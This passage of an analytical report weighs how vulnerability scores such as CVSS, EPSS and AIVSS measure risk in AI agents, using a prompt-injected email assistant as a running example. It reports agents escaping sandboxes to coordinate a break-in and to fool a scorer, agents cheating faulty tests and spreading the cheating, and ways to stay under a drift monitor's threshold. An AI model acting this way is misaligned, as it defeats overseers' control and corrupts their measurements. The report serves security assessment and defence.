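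Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in the KEV catalogue, and CVSS gave 12 of them a score of 7 or more. EPSS gave nine of the 13 a probability below 10% and one a higher probability, and had no score for the other three. Koscinski and colleagues concluded that EPSS "underperforms as a predictive tool".

The result for CVSS is less impressive than it looks because more than half of the 600 flaws were in its top three groups, which cover scores of 7 and above. A team that fixed every flaw in those groups would have worked on over 300 to deal with 12, a precision below 4% and less than twice as good as chance.

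The test's timing was also unfair to EPSS. The study used EPSS scores from a single day, 9 July 2024, when some of the flaws were three months old and others had just come out. To avoid this problem, Martinuz and Ceravolo scored every flaw at the same age.

A second analysis in the study covered all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalogue and found that fewer than 20% had ever had an EPSS probability above 50% before they were listed. But 50% is a very high bar for a forecast that covers only 30 days. Hellsten and colleagues convert the monthly probability into a yearly one by assuming that it stays the same:

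```
yearly probability = 1 − (1 − monthly probability)^(365 ÷ 30)
```

A flaw with a 10% chance of being exploited each month has about a 72% chance of being exploited within a year. Such a flaw deserves attention, but Koscinski and colleagues would count it as one that EPSS failed to flag.

The missing scores are a more serious weakness. EPSS had no score for 142 of the 600 Microsoft flaws on the chosen day, and 22% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue had no EPSS score before they were listed. An assessor can work out a static score as soon as someone describes the flaw, which helps when attackers move quickly. SSVC's results can't settle the matter, because the team used a flaw's presence in the KEV catalogue as evidence of active attacks when assigning the ratings, so the ratings already included the outcome being tested.

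Disagreement between scores can also affect practical decisions, but it doesn't show which score is right. Hellsten and colleagues applied four scoring systems to a model of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and found that the choice of system could change which defences looked most urgent. Although the network had been attacked, EPSS gave very low probabilities to flaws in substation equipment, since ordinary criminals can't easily make money from them.

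Similarly, few people would want to attack an AI agent that controls a city's water supply, and a model trained on common crimes would probably rate the chance of an attack as tiny, but the damage could be enormous. This is the strongest argument for keeping a separate severity score such as CVSS or AIVSS, even if it predicts attacks badly. The studies above can't confirm that such a score measures severity, because they count exploited flaws, not damage. Koscinski and colleagues call the lack of data on actual impact a major obstacle to better scores.

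### Scores for attacks on language models

The evidence on AI systems is thinner. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) examines whether older scoring systems can distinguish between different attacks on language models. It covers 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned training data and copying a model through its answers. The paper scores each attack under CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's older Risk Rating method and DREAD, which rates a threat on five factors such as damage and ease of discovery.

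Three language models, including GPT-4o, scored the 56 attacks, and the researchers averaged the ratings and checked the models' reasoning. To measure how much each factor varied, they used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for numerical ratings and entropy for categories. Entropy is zero if every attack gets the same value, such as Network for the attack vector, and rises as the attacks spread more evenly across the possible values.

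The study found "minimal variation" between attacks and concluded that many of the factors don't suit language models. Factors with more general definitions separated the attacks better. This partly supports OWASP's view that AI systems need something beyond CVSS. But some of the attacks may be about equally severe, in which case similar scores would be correct. Averaging three ratings and rounding the result also removes some variation. The study had no outcomes to compare the scores with, so a system that spread the scores out at random would have looked better than one that correctly gave the attacks similar scores.

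A scoring system designed for agents may have the same problem. *Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records*, a newer catalogue, lists 45 classes of attack on agent components such as plugins and system prompts, each with an AIVSS score. Forty are rated Medium, three High and two Low, so the severity bands barely distinguish between them.

The catalogue labels its scores AIVSS v0.8, but the formula it gives averages the base score and the factor sum, as v0.5 did, and then applies the mitigation factor from v0.8. Under OWASP's actual v0.8 formula, many of the 40 Medium ratings would probably be High or Critical. Comparing the catalogue's scores with later attacks would therefore test a formula that OWASP never published.

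The papers on TrustX, CORTEX, AURA and GovTech's framework don't compare their results with later attacks or losses. CORTEX uses incident data to calculate its score, so the same incidents can't be used to test it. The demonstrations in *Beyond the Mandate* show that attackers could carry out the eight threats rated High. To learn whether the ratings were informative, researchers would have to try just as hard to carry out the threats rated Medium and Low, and see whether those attacks succeeded less often or did less damage.

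Nobody could yet train an equivalent of EPSS for agents the same way. Empirical Security sees attackers exploit about 12,000 different software flaws a month, and it can match each attack to a flaw because every published flaw has a standard identifier. A prompt injection that works on one company's email assistant usually has no identifier, and the company may never report it.

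## What does a static score miss once an agent runs?

A static score reflects an agent as it was when someone scored it, provided they described it accurately. Replacing the email assistant's underlying model with one that follows instructions in hostile messages far more often might not change its AIVSS score.

### Three changes to the email assistant

Suppose the assistant has a prompt injection flaw with a base score of 6.9. Anyone on the internet can easily exploit it by sending a message, but doing so exposes and alters only a limited amount of mail. With a factor sum of 5.0, the default threat multiplier and no credit for defences, the AIVSS v0.8 score is 8.4. The table shows three changes to this example, made one at a time.

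| Change | Inputs that change | Base score | Factor sum | Score | Who would have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.9 | 5.0 | 8.4 (High) | |
| Access to the company's cloud storage | Tools, harm to subsequent systems | 7.9 | 5.5 | 9.0 (Critical) | The developer who adds the tool |
| New underlying model | None | 6.9 | 5.0 | 8.4 (High) | Whoever follows the model provider's releases |
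| Connection to a bookkeeping agent | Multi-agent, harm to subsequent systems | 7.9 | 5.5 | 9.0 (Critical) | The owners of both agents |

The new tool lets the assistant read, change and delete files that the whole company uses. This raises the tools rating from 0.5 to 1, which alone would bring the score to 8.6. But an attacker can now also do serious damage beyond the assistant, so the three subsequent-system metrics go from None to High and the CVSS base score rises to 7.9. An assessor who updated the ten ratings but not the CVSS vector would leave the flaw in the High band when it belongs in Critical.

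The new model doesn't change any of these inputs. No factor covers how well a model resists hostile instructions, and CVSS doesn't measure how many attempts an attacker needs. The score would stay at 8.4 even if the success rate of hostile messages rose from one in a hundred to one in two.

The mitigation factor should change, however, if the owner had claimed credit for a defence. Suppose the owner had thoroughly tested a filter with the old model and claimed strong mitigation, which gave a score of 5.6 (Medium). Those tests don't show how well the filter works with the new model. If the assessor cut the credit to partial until someone repeated the tests, the score would rise to 7.0 (High).

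The third change also affects the bookkeeping agent's scores. Its assessor may have assumed that only employees with an account could give it instructions. Now a stranger can reach it through the assistant, so flaws that used to require privileges to exploit may no longer require them. The finance team, which runs the bookkeeping agent, may not know that the assistant is connected to it.

OWASP tells organisations to reassess an agent at scheduled reviews and after any change that may alter its risk. Its examples include a new agent, tool, model, memory store or outside integration, a new kind of attack, and new regulatory guidance.

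This list includes all three changes to the assistant, but it only helps if somebody knows the changes have happened. A provider can update a hosted model without the customer doing anything. The general rule also covers edits to the agent's instructions and wider permissions for an existing tool, though they aren't among the examples. OWASP gives an "AI Reliability & Policy Engineer" the job of keeping defences effective as models and environments change, but few small companies are likely to have one.

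### Declared and actual properties

An agent can also differ from its description even if nobody has changed it. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to other software. OWASP cites research that found that many of these servers accept connections from anyone on the same local network. If the documentation describes such a server as open only to programs on one machine, an assessor will rate the attack vector Local when it should be Adjacent.

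Leftover access causes similar errors. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and still uses them. The email assistant scored 0 for identity because it has one account. If a technician once logged it into an administrator's mailbox and the session never expired, that 0 is wrong, and the design documents would not show the error.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a post of the same name that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed computing environments) used the board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them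 later joined the attack, according to METR's summary, which Argentina's defence university republished as *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and could not examine everything, but the basic facts are enough to show the problem with a static score. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. AIVSS gives an isolated agent 0 on the multi-agent factor, so an assessor working from the design would have had no reason to choose another score. But the agents' behaviour fits the description of 1, which covers complex groups and swarms.

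Correcting that rating would add only 0.3 points to the score of a flaw with a base score of 6.9. Wrongly trusting the sandbox could cause a larger error, because the assessor would then rate damage to outside systems as None in the base score. Even with correct inputs, AIVSS scores one flaw in one agent and cannot represent hundreds of agents working together.

### Effects that appear only in combination

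OWASP acknowledges this limit by telling assessors to consider "interaction effects", which the AIVSS formula has no term for. These are risks that arise from a combination of agents, tools, policies and workflows and that nobody would see by examining each part alone.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent pays an invoice only if it finds a copy in the company's cloud storage. An attacker who controls the assistant can get a false invoice paid only if the assistant is connected to both the storage and the bookkeeping agent, because it has to save the invoice and then ask for payment. AIVSS gives the assistant 9.0 with either connection alone and 9.1 with both.

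Agents can also change one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Cheating meant writing code that passed the faulty test.

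Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Two agents with the same design in such a network would get the same AIVSS ratings, including a 1 for the multi-agent factor, although one might be far more likely to cheat because of its neighbour.

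The two groups in the network figures may also have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of their problems. The team experiments are better evidence of influence, because in many of them Vaid planted the record and varied only what it contained. With a single accepted cheat in the record, the cheating rate of gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, while that of gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Replacing one model with another can therefore matter a great deal, yet doing so left the email assistant's score at 8.4.

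Telling agents in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. An edit to an agent's instructions can therefore matter as much as a new tool, so an assessor has reason to record such edits.

An AI reviewer was good at catching cheats but much less good at preventing further ones. It approved only one of 172 cheats, which an assessor might well accept as strong mitigation. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, almost always after the reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

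It isn't clear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and passing a test dishonestly is very different from leaking invoices. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents in the July incident probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The figures may therefore overstate how much of what happened was due to influence from other agents.

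### RiskRubric: scores from testing

Testing the running system is the most direct way to correct a wrong description of it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has tested AI models this way since September 2025 with a rating system called RiskRubric. RiskRubric runs automated attacks on each model, combines the results with public information, and gives the model a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F.

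*RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes a second version of RiskRubric, planned for the third quarter of 2026, that also rates MCP servers and agents. The new version tests agents by having them carry out whole tasks. The Alliance's announcement, *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone*, lists only MCP servers as added coverage, so a company that wants an agent rating should check whether one exists.

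The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) measures the risk that remains after a system's defences are applied. Its score combines impact, likelihood and the share of attacks that succeed. A scanner (an automated testing system) might send the email assistant 1,000 hostile messages. If the old model obeyed 20 and the new one 150, the RiskRubric rating would get worse after the model change, but the AIVSS score would stay the same.

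The total combines six categories, with security weighted at 20% and transparency, reliability, privacy, safety and excessive agency at 16% each. Excessive agency, which covers whether a system stays within its limits, replaces a category for the vendor's reputation. If the total is a plain weighted average, an agent that ignored its limits completely but scored perfectly on everything else would still get 84 out of 100. The new version also adjusts the scoring for each type of system, which could make the penalty for agents larger.

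The first version relied on a single scanner. The second allows several organisations to run their own, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. Each organisation must keep its raw test results for audit, state which version of the method it uses and disclose when it rates its own products. Its scanner must also give stable scores when it repeats a test.

Each score comes with a confidence index based on how many scanners contributed to it. This is more informative than a bare number, but it is a weak measure of confidence. The index is higher for three scanners that only send hostile text than for one that also hides instructions in an attachment. It is also the same whether three scanners agree or give scores of 90, 60 and 30.

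The scanners aren't fully independent of the method either. Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) and helped develop the scoring, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*. Such overlap is common in technical standards, and the rules on disclosure and raw results give outsiders some way to check.

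Catteddu argues that the first version proved a structured, evidence-based rating was possible and that buyers found the grades useful. He gives no figures on how closely two scanners agree on the same system or whether systems with worse grades later have more incidents. RiskRubric has better inputs than AIVSS, but its scores haven't yet been shown to be more reliable or to predict harm better.

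### Recursive Governance: a score with monitoring

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, keep a static score and add software that monitors for changes. They designed the framework for banks, which already keep inventories of their financial models. In their version, the inventory controls whether an agent may run, and an agent without a valid test result can't.

The static part is a risk score that depends mainly on impact and autonomy:

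```
risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools
```

Impact is scored from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for irreversible actions. The tool total is capped at 20, and the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above are in Tier 1, the most dangerous, and those below 15.2 are in Tier 3.

Suppose the email assistant has impact and autonomy ratings of 5 each. Reading mail adds 0.5 tool points, saving notes 2.5 and sending mail 5, so the assistant's risk score is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 8 = 18.2, which is Tier 2. Giving it the ability to delete files in cloud storage adds another 5 tool points and raises the score to 20.2, still Tier 2. The assistant would reach Tier 1 only if the business also raised its impact rating, for example to 8, which gives 29.2.

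The cap keeps a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. The number of tools alone can still lift an agent's tier under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, although they claim it never can. An agent with an impact of 5, an autonomy of 4 and no tools scores 12.0 and is in Tier 3. With 40 tools that only read internal data, it scores 20.0 and is in Tier 2.

The second part of the framework deals with connections between agents. The inventory records which agents use the output of which others. When an agent fails its tests, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through a chain. If the email assistant failed, the software would also block the bookkeeping agent. AIVSS has no comparable feature, since its score for each flaw does not depend on the condition of neighbouring agents.

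The software can only follow connections declared in each agent's configuration, so its map would not have included the message board in the July incident. It also starts blocking only after an agent has failed a test on its own, and most of Vaid's agents behaved well when they worked alone.

Drift detection, the third part, might catch what the map misses. It compares the reasoning an agent writes before acting with a baseline from approved test runs. A language model converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software averages the latest 100 lists. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between that average and the baseline, so it is 0 when the two point in the same direction. If drift exceeds a threshold, a person reviews the agent. The software takes the agent out of service if drift exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or the review takes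 too long.

Averaging makes the method better at finding lasting changes than single attacks. In the simulation described below, the thresholds for Tier 2 agents were about 0.03. If 99 of the email assistant's last 100 runs matched the baseline exactly and the other, in which an invoice was stolen, used completely unrelated reasoning, the drift would be about 0.00005. Roughly 20 of the 100 runs would have to go wrong in the same way to reach the threshold, which might happen if a false rule in memory affected every message.

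Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what a model is doing. They add that an attacker who knows the baseline could cause harm while keeping the drift below the threshold.

The framework deals best with model updates, which AIVSS misses completely. The software regularly checks with the provider which version of the model is running. If the version has changed, it suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and requires a new round of tests. It also suspends an agent whose instructions no longer match the registered version. This makes the software responsible for detecting changes, but the email assistant would be out of service after every model update until it passed the new tests.

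The evidence comes from a simulation of 17 invented agents with synthetic data and no real language model. When one agent that executes trades failed, the software blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. The software's rule is to block dependent agents, so this result shows that the program works as designed but not that the rule prevents harm. Drift detection separated all seven disturbed agents from the ten normal ones, but the disturbed agents' drift was 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the test doesn't show how well the method would detect subtler changes.

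In the simulation, a common way to set the threshold would have flagged about 90% of normal Tier 1 agents for review, because it compared samples of the wrong size. A company that used this method without correcting the sample size would soon start ignoring the alerts.

### The case for static scores

None of these methods can replace a static score before a company has built or bought an agent. Drift detection for a Tier 2 agent needs at least 200 recorded runs, and people have to check at least 20 of them. Attack tests need a working agent and a safe place to run it, which is hard to arrange for a system that controls a water supply.

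Static scores are also easy to audit. Anyone with the CVSS vector, the ten ratings and the two multipliers can repeat the AIVSS calculation in a few minutes and dispute a particular rating. Repeating an attack test requires the same attacks and the same model version, and even then the agent may respond differently the second time.

Measured scores also go out of date. At launch, the Cloud Security Alliance described the AI model ratings in the first version of RiskRubric as refreshed monthly, while in its *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) it promises a new score every day. With monthly updates, a grade could describe a model that the provider replaced weeks earlier.

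An agent can also do well in testing and still be vulnerable. If the email assistant resists all 300 hostile messages in a test, the true success rate of such messages could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent another 300 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The result also applies only to the kinds of message the testers tried, so an attacker who hides the instruction in a calendar invitation may succeed much more often.

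Agents can also corrupt a measurement. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the July incident tried to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. A static score doesn't have this weakness because the agent takes no part in producing it.

A company can use the static assessment to decide what to test. Every 0 among the ten ratings is a claim that the agent lacks something, and a false 0 is easy to overlook because it gives nobody a reason to investigate. For the email assistant, someone could check which accounts it can use and whether any other agent can send it instructions. For 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, the obvious claim to test was that they couldn't communicate.

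## Which decisions can the scores support?

AIVSS scores can help one team roughly prioritize its own repairs. They aren't yet enough on their own to decide whether to release an agent, which of two products to buy or how much to charge for insurance.

Each decision needs something different from a score. Suppose an assessor rates every flaw one point too high. This doesn't affect the order in which a company repairs the flaws. But if the company blocks any agent with a flaw rated 7.0 or above, it will block some agents it should have released. A buyer who compares a product scored by this assessor with one scored by a more lenient assessor may choose the wrong one. An insurer can't use either assessor's scores without knowing what a point is worth in dollars.

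| Decision | What the score has to get right | What AIVSS v0.8 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering repairs | Which flaws are worse than others | A ranking, very close to the CVSS order in OWASP's examples |
| Approving a release | Where acceptable risk ends | Severity bands borrowed from CVSS |
| Comparing products | The same scale for every assessor | A rubric that assessors can read in two ways |
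| Pricing insurance | How often losses happen and how large they are | No link to losses |

### Ordering repairs with a decision tree

A team can't tell from a score of 8.4 what to do or by when. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the number with a decision tree. The assessor answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and the combination of answers leads to an action. In the version published by CISA (2022), the questions cover whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how it affects safety and how widespread the product is. Organisations with different jobs can use different trees. CISA recommends its own tree to organisations that must consider a flaw's effect on others, and refers the rest to alternatives.

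OWASP wants a tree for agents that turns AIVSS severity bands into decisions. The draft tree, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, doesn't do this, because it has no input for an AIVSS score or even a CVSS score. It asks three questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How far has exploitation gone? | None; public proof of concept or well-known method; active attacks |
| What kind of agent is it? | Copilot (heavily constrained, with human oversight); specialist (significant autonomy in one domain); prime mover (broad autonomy, can direct other systems) |
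| How much could a compromise affect? | Contained (one user's data or a non-critical system); significant (a major business function); critical (the organisation's survival or public safety) |

Of the 27 combinations, one leads to Defer, seven to Scheduled, eleven to Out-of-Cycle and eight to Immediate. In SSVC, Scheduled means a repair during regular maintenance, Out-of-Cycle means a repair sooner, and Immediate means the team drops other work.

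A second table, CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, determines the kind of agent by combining its power to act, its links to its surroundings and its predictability. Narrower questions determine each of these. *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft* (ahouseholder, 2025) splits up the questions because a single table would need more than half a million rows. The draft is a work in progress, and its introduction is still a placeholder.

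The email assistant is fairly easy to classify. It sends mail without asking but reaches only one mailbox, so its power to act is either "capable" or "high leverage". Its long-term memory means its surroundings can't be "isolated", and "connected" fits because it works alone from one account. Its behaviour is "uncertain" because its logs record what it did but not why. The assistant is a specialist under either rating of its power to act.

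The other two questions are harder. Prompt injection methods are well known, so the answer on exploitation is at least "public proof of concept". Attackers have also used prompt injection against real systems, but the draft is unclear on whether attacks on other products count as active exploitation of this assistant's flaw. The effect of a compromise is contained if the mailbox belongs to a private person, and probably significant if it belongs to the head of a company's accounts department.

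| | Contained | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Public proof of concept | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| Active attacks | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate |

The tree therefore depends on judgement as much as AIVSS does, and a single answer can matter more. The doubt about exploitation changes when the team has to act under the tree, but it would move the AIVSS v0.8 score for the assistant's flaw (base score 6.9) only from 8.4 to 8.5.

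In return, the team gets an instruction it can trace to three answers. It also doesn't have to rate the agent again for every flaw, because CERT/CC recommends classifying the agent as a whole and revisiting that classification periodically, for example after major updates. This removes the ambiguity in AIVSS over whether to rate the whole agent or only what is relevant to one attack.

The draft loses the most by using so little information about the flaw itself. Two of its three questions describe the agent and what it can affect. Read literally, the tree gives the same action for a bug that reveals the assistant's version number and a bug that exposes the whole mailbox, as long as exploitation has gone equally far. An agent that runs a city's water supply would probably be a prime mover with critical impact, and every flaw in such an agent is Immediate, even one that nobody knows how to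 exploit. The tree would not help a team with thirty of these flaws decide which to fix first.

The draft is also inconsistent about human approval. If the owner had to approve everything the assistant did, the assistant would fit CERT/CC's description of a copilot, because it also can't run code. But under the detailed table, which CERT/CC recommends, it would remain a specialist until the owner also made its behaviour fully traceable.

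A separate prototype, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, keeps the CVSS severity and avoids arithmetic on ordinal scores. It links each flaw to the agent risk factors it affects and records whether each factor is present, absent, uncertain or not yet evaluated. It sorts flaws first by that status and then by CVSS severity. A Medium flaw linked to a factor that is present therefore ranks above a Critical flaw linked to one not yet evaluated, so a team could lower a Critical flaw's rank by leaving its linked factor unevaluated.

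### Approving a release

OWASP proposes a governance board of senior managers, including the heads of security and privacy and the company's top lawyer, to decide which kinds of agent the company allows, where they may run and what controls they need. A separate classification committee would use AIVSS scores and its own judgement to label each agent High, Moderate or Low risk. The label would determine how much testing the agent gets before release, whether it needs simulated attacks or human approval steps, and whether the board or a small release committee must sign off.

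The committee classifies agents, but AIVSS scores individual flaws. OWASP forbids averaging those scores and gives no other rule for turning them into a classification of the agent. If the committee used the highest score, an agent with one flaw at 7.1 would look worse than an agent with twenty flaws at 6.9. The three labels also don't correspond to the four severity bands, so two companies with identical scores could label the same agent differently.

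Some of that freedom is reasonable, because a hospital and a games company can tolerate different risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which co-published v0.8, takes a similar view of financial firms. In its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC advises against using universal numerical thresholds to judge which deployments matter most. It lets the institution that deploys the agent decide what risk is acceptable.

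Using a score to decide which agents need closer review is safer than using it to approve them. A wrong approval could do far more harm than losing a few days to an unnecessary review, so a company can set the threshold for review low and accept some false alarms.

OWASP also suggests recording a score for each of the ten core risks in a risk register, the list of risks that a company tracks. One core risk can cover many flaws, and OWASP doesn't say which flaw's score to use. Its guidance also describes splitting the score into base, agent-specific and impact parts, but that breakdown comes from the project's old weighted formula, not v0.8. A useful entry would include the flaw, the AIVSS version and the ratings.

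### How a team can lower its own score

If a company blocks releases that score 7.0 or higher, its developers have a reason to claim strong mitigation, because that claim keeps any flaw's rating at Medium or below. All ten of OWASP's examples would be blocked without the claim and allowed with it, so the release decision would in effect depend on that one claim about defences.

A team can reach a passing score with smaller claims. The email assistant's flaw scores 8.4 without mitigation and 7.0 with partial mitigation, which still fails. If the team also lowers one of the ten factors by half a point, the score drops to 6.9 and the assistant passes. A reviewer might not notice, because careful assessors could differ by half a point on three of the assistant's factors. A team could also declare that nobody knows of an exploit after making little effort to find one.

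Developers can honestly overrate a filter they built, because they tend to believe that it works. OWASP's definition of strong mitigation requires validation but doesn't list what evidence counts.

AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board has a more detailed list. The next table adapts that list to a filter that stops the email assistant from sending invoices to strangers. The fourth row comes from OWASP's condition that a strong defence should block actions when it fails.

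| What the team claims | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|
| The filter protects the assistant now in use | The model version, instructions, tools and permissions in the test, matched against the live system |
| It stops realistic attacks | The test messages, a pass mark set in advance, all the failures, and new tests after any repair |
| It works consistently | Live records of messages, the filter's decisions and any human overrides |
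| It blocks messages if it stops working | A demonstration in which someone switches off the filter and outgoing mail stops |
| The results are current | The test date, an expiry date and the changes that require a new test |

AIUC warns auditors not to rely on a model's written account of its reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached a decision. Records of an agent's inputs, tool calls and permissions are better evidence because auditors can check them.

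Who sets the mitigation factor matters as much as the evidence. If the product team sets it, the committee is reviewing the team's own opinion of its work. Someone outside the team should set it, and the committee should see the score with and without the factor, so that the team has to justify the difference.

### Comparing products

A buyer who asks two vendors for their highest AIVSS score will mostly learn how hard each vendor looked for flaws. A vendor that tests thoroughly finds more flaws, and a product with no known flaws has no score. OWASP states in its disclaimer that using AIVSS doesn't certify or endorse any product.

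Comparisons make more sense when the same people score the same threats under several designs, as *Beyond the Mandate* did for five ways of deploying Google's payments protocol. Among attacks that make a purchase differ from what the user intended, the design in which agents share a tool server made the most threats worse. A company choosing between designs could use that result even if the scores mean little outside the study.

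Buyers may prefer a certificate to a risk score. In 2025, AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability. An outside firm audits the vendor each year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

Alongside v0.8, the AIVSS project published a crosswalk, a table that matches AIVSS entries with those of AIUC-1. A company that finds a tool misuse flaw could use it to look for relevant AIUC-1 controls, such as limits on which tools an agent may call. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter that supports AIUC-1, describes such mappings as a way to build on existing standards instead of adding another one.

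A match between a risk and a control shows that the control is relevant, not that it works in a particular agent, so an assessor shouldn't treat an AIUC-1 certificate as proof of strong mitigation. The standard may also lack controls that an agent needs. Another OWASP project compared AIUC-1 with its own list of the top ten agent risks, which derives from the AIVSS core risks. It found eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, particularly on agent identity and containing agents while they run.

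Certificates are also hard to compare, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses which agent to certify. A vendor might certify an assistant that only drafts replies but sell another that sends them. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

### Pricing insurance

An insurer needs to know how often a customer is likely to suffer a loss and how large the loss might be. Suppose two companies run identical email assistants with the same flaw, scored at 8.4. An insurer that set premiums from the score alone would charge both companies the same amount, even though one could lose at most $5,000 through its invoices and the other $5 million.

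AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board suggests measures closer to what an insurer needs, including the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, the records it can reach, and the time it would take to detect and reverse a mistake. AIVSS doesn't record any of these as an amount of money or time.

AIUC also wants firms to track how many businesses depend on the same model or platform. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. The expected total is $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. But if every customer uses the same model and one attack works on all of them, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then $100 million at once. A score for one flaw in one agent doesn't measure the risk of many customers having losses at the same time.

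Incident records don't yet give insurers the average loss for each kind of risk. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) labels 451 incidents with codes from OWASP's top ten list for agents, but uses the codes as a search index and not as a measure of severity or risk. It gives 350 of the incidents more than one code. To calculate the averages, an insurer would need the amount lost in each incident and a way to divide it among the incident's codes.

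In Deploy Securely's podcast episode *Insuring AI in an agentic future*, AIUC's Emil Bender Lassen discusses how the AIUC-1 standard drives insurance rates. An AIVSS score might therefore affect a premium indirectly, if it led a company to adopt controls that AIUC-1 requires. Nobody appears to have published a method for converting the score itself into a premium.

### Who uses AIVSS and who writes it

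Most documented uses of AIVSS are in research and reference material, such as *Beyond the Mandate* and the AVE catalogue of attacks on agents. No named company appears to have published an account of using AIVSS to approve a release or decide which flaws to fix. Companies rarely publish lists of their own flaws, so they could be using AIVSS more than public documents show.

OWASP writes in v0.8 that organisations that have used AIVSS successfully over several rounds of assessment typically build up collections of recurring flaws, but it names none of these organisations. Other material expresses support for AIVSS but doesn't report its use. Huang's announcement of v0.8 calls the joint publication a "landmark collaboration", and Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* argues that agents need their own scoring system. Lakera sells AI security, and its David Haber is a founding member of the AIVSS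 project.

Many contributors have a commercial interest in the result. The founding members include people from security vendors, AI developers such as Google and Anthropic, and large buyers such as JP Morgan and American Express. AIUC represents insurers, and OWASP thanks Lassen for his guidance on v0.8. AIUC-1 has a similar mix of contributors. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, they include more than 100 security executives, and AIUC's investors include a founder of Anthropic.

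A framework would probably be worse without security vendors, who see new attacks early; developers, who know how agents work; buyers, who know which decisions they face; and insurers, who have a reason to care about actual losses. But the pessimistic defaults in v0.8 suit security vendors, who sell more when agents look dangerous, and the large discount for strong mitigation suits developers, who sell more when agents look safe. That doesn't show that anyone chose the values for commercial reasons, and OWASP gives security arguments for both. The values would be easier to trust if the project published who proposed each one and what evidence they offered.

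AIUC has the most concentrated conflict of interest, because it writes AIUC-1, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, whom the vendors choose. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That risk gives AIUC a good reason to be strict when it insures the agent and bears much of the loss, but much less when a vendor buys only the certificate.
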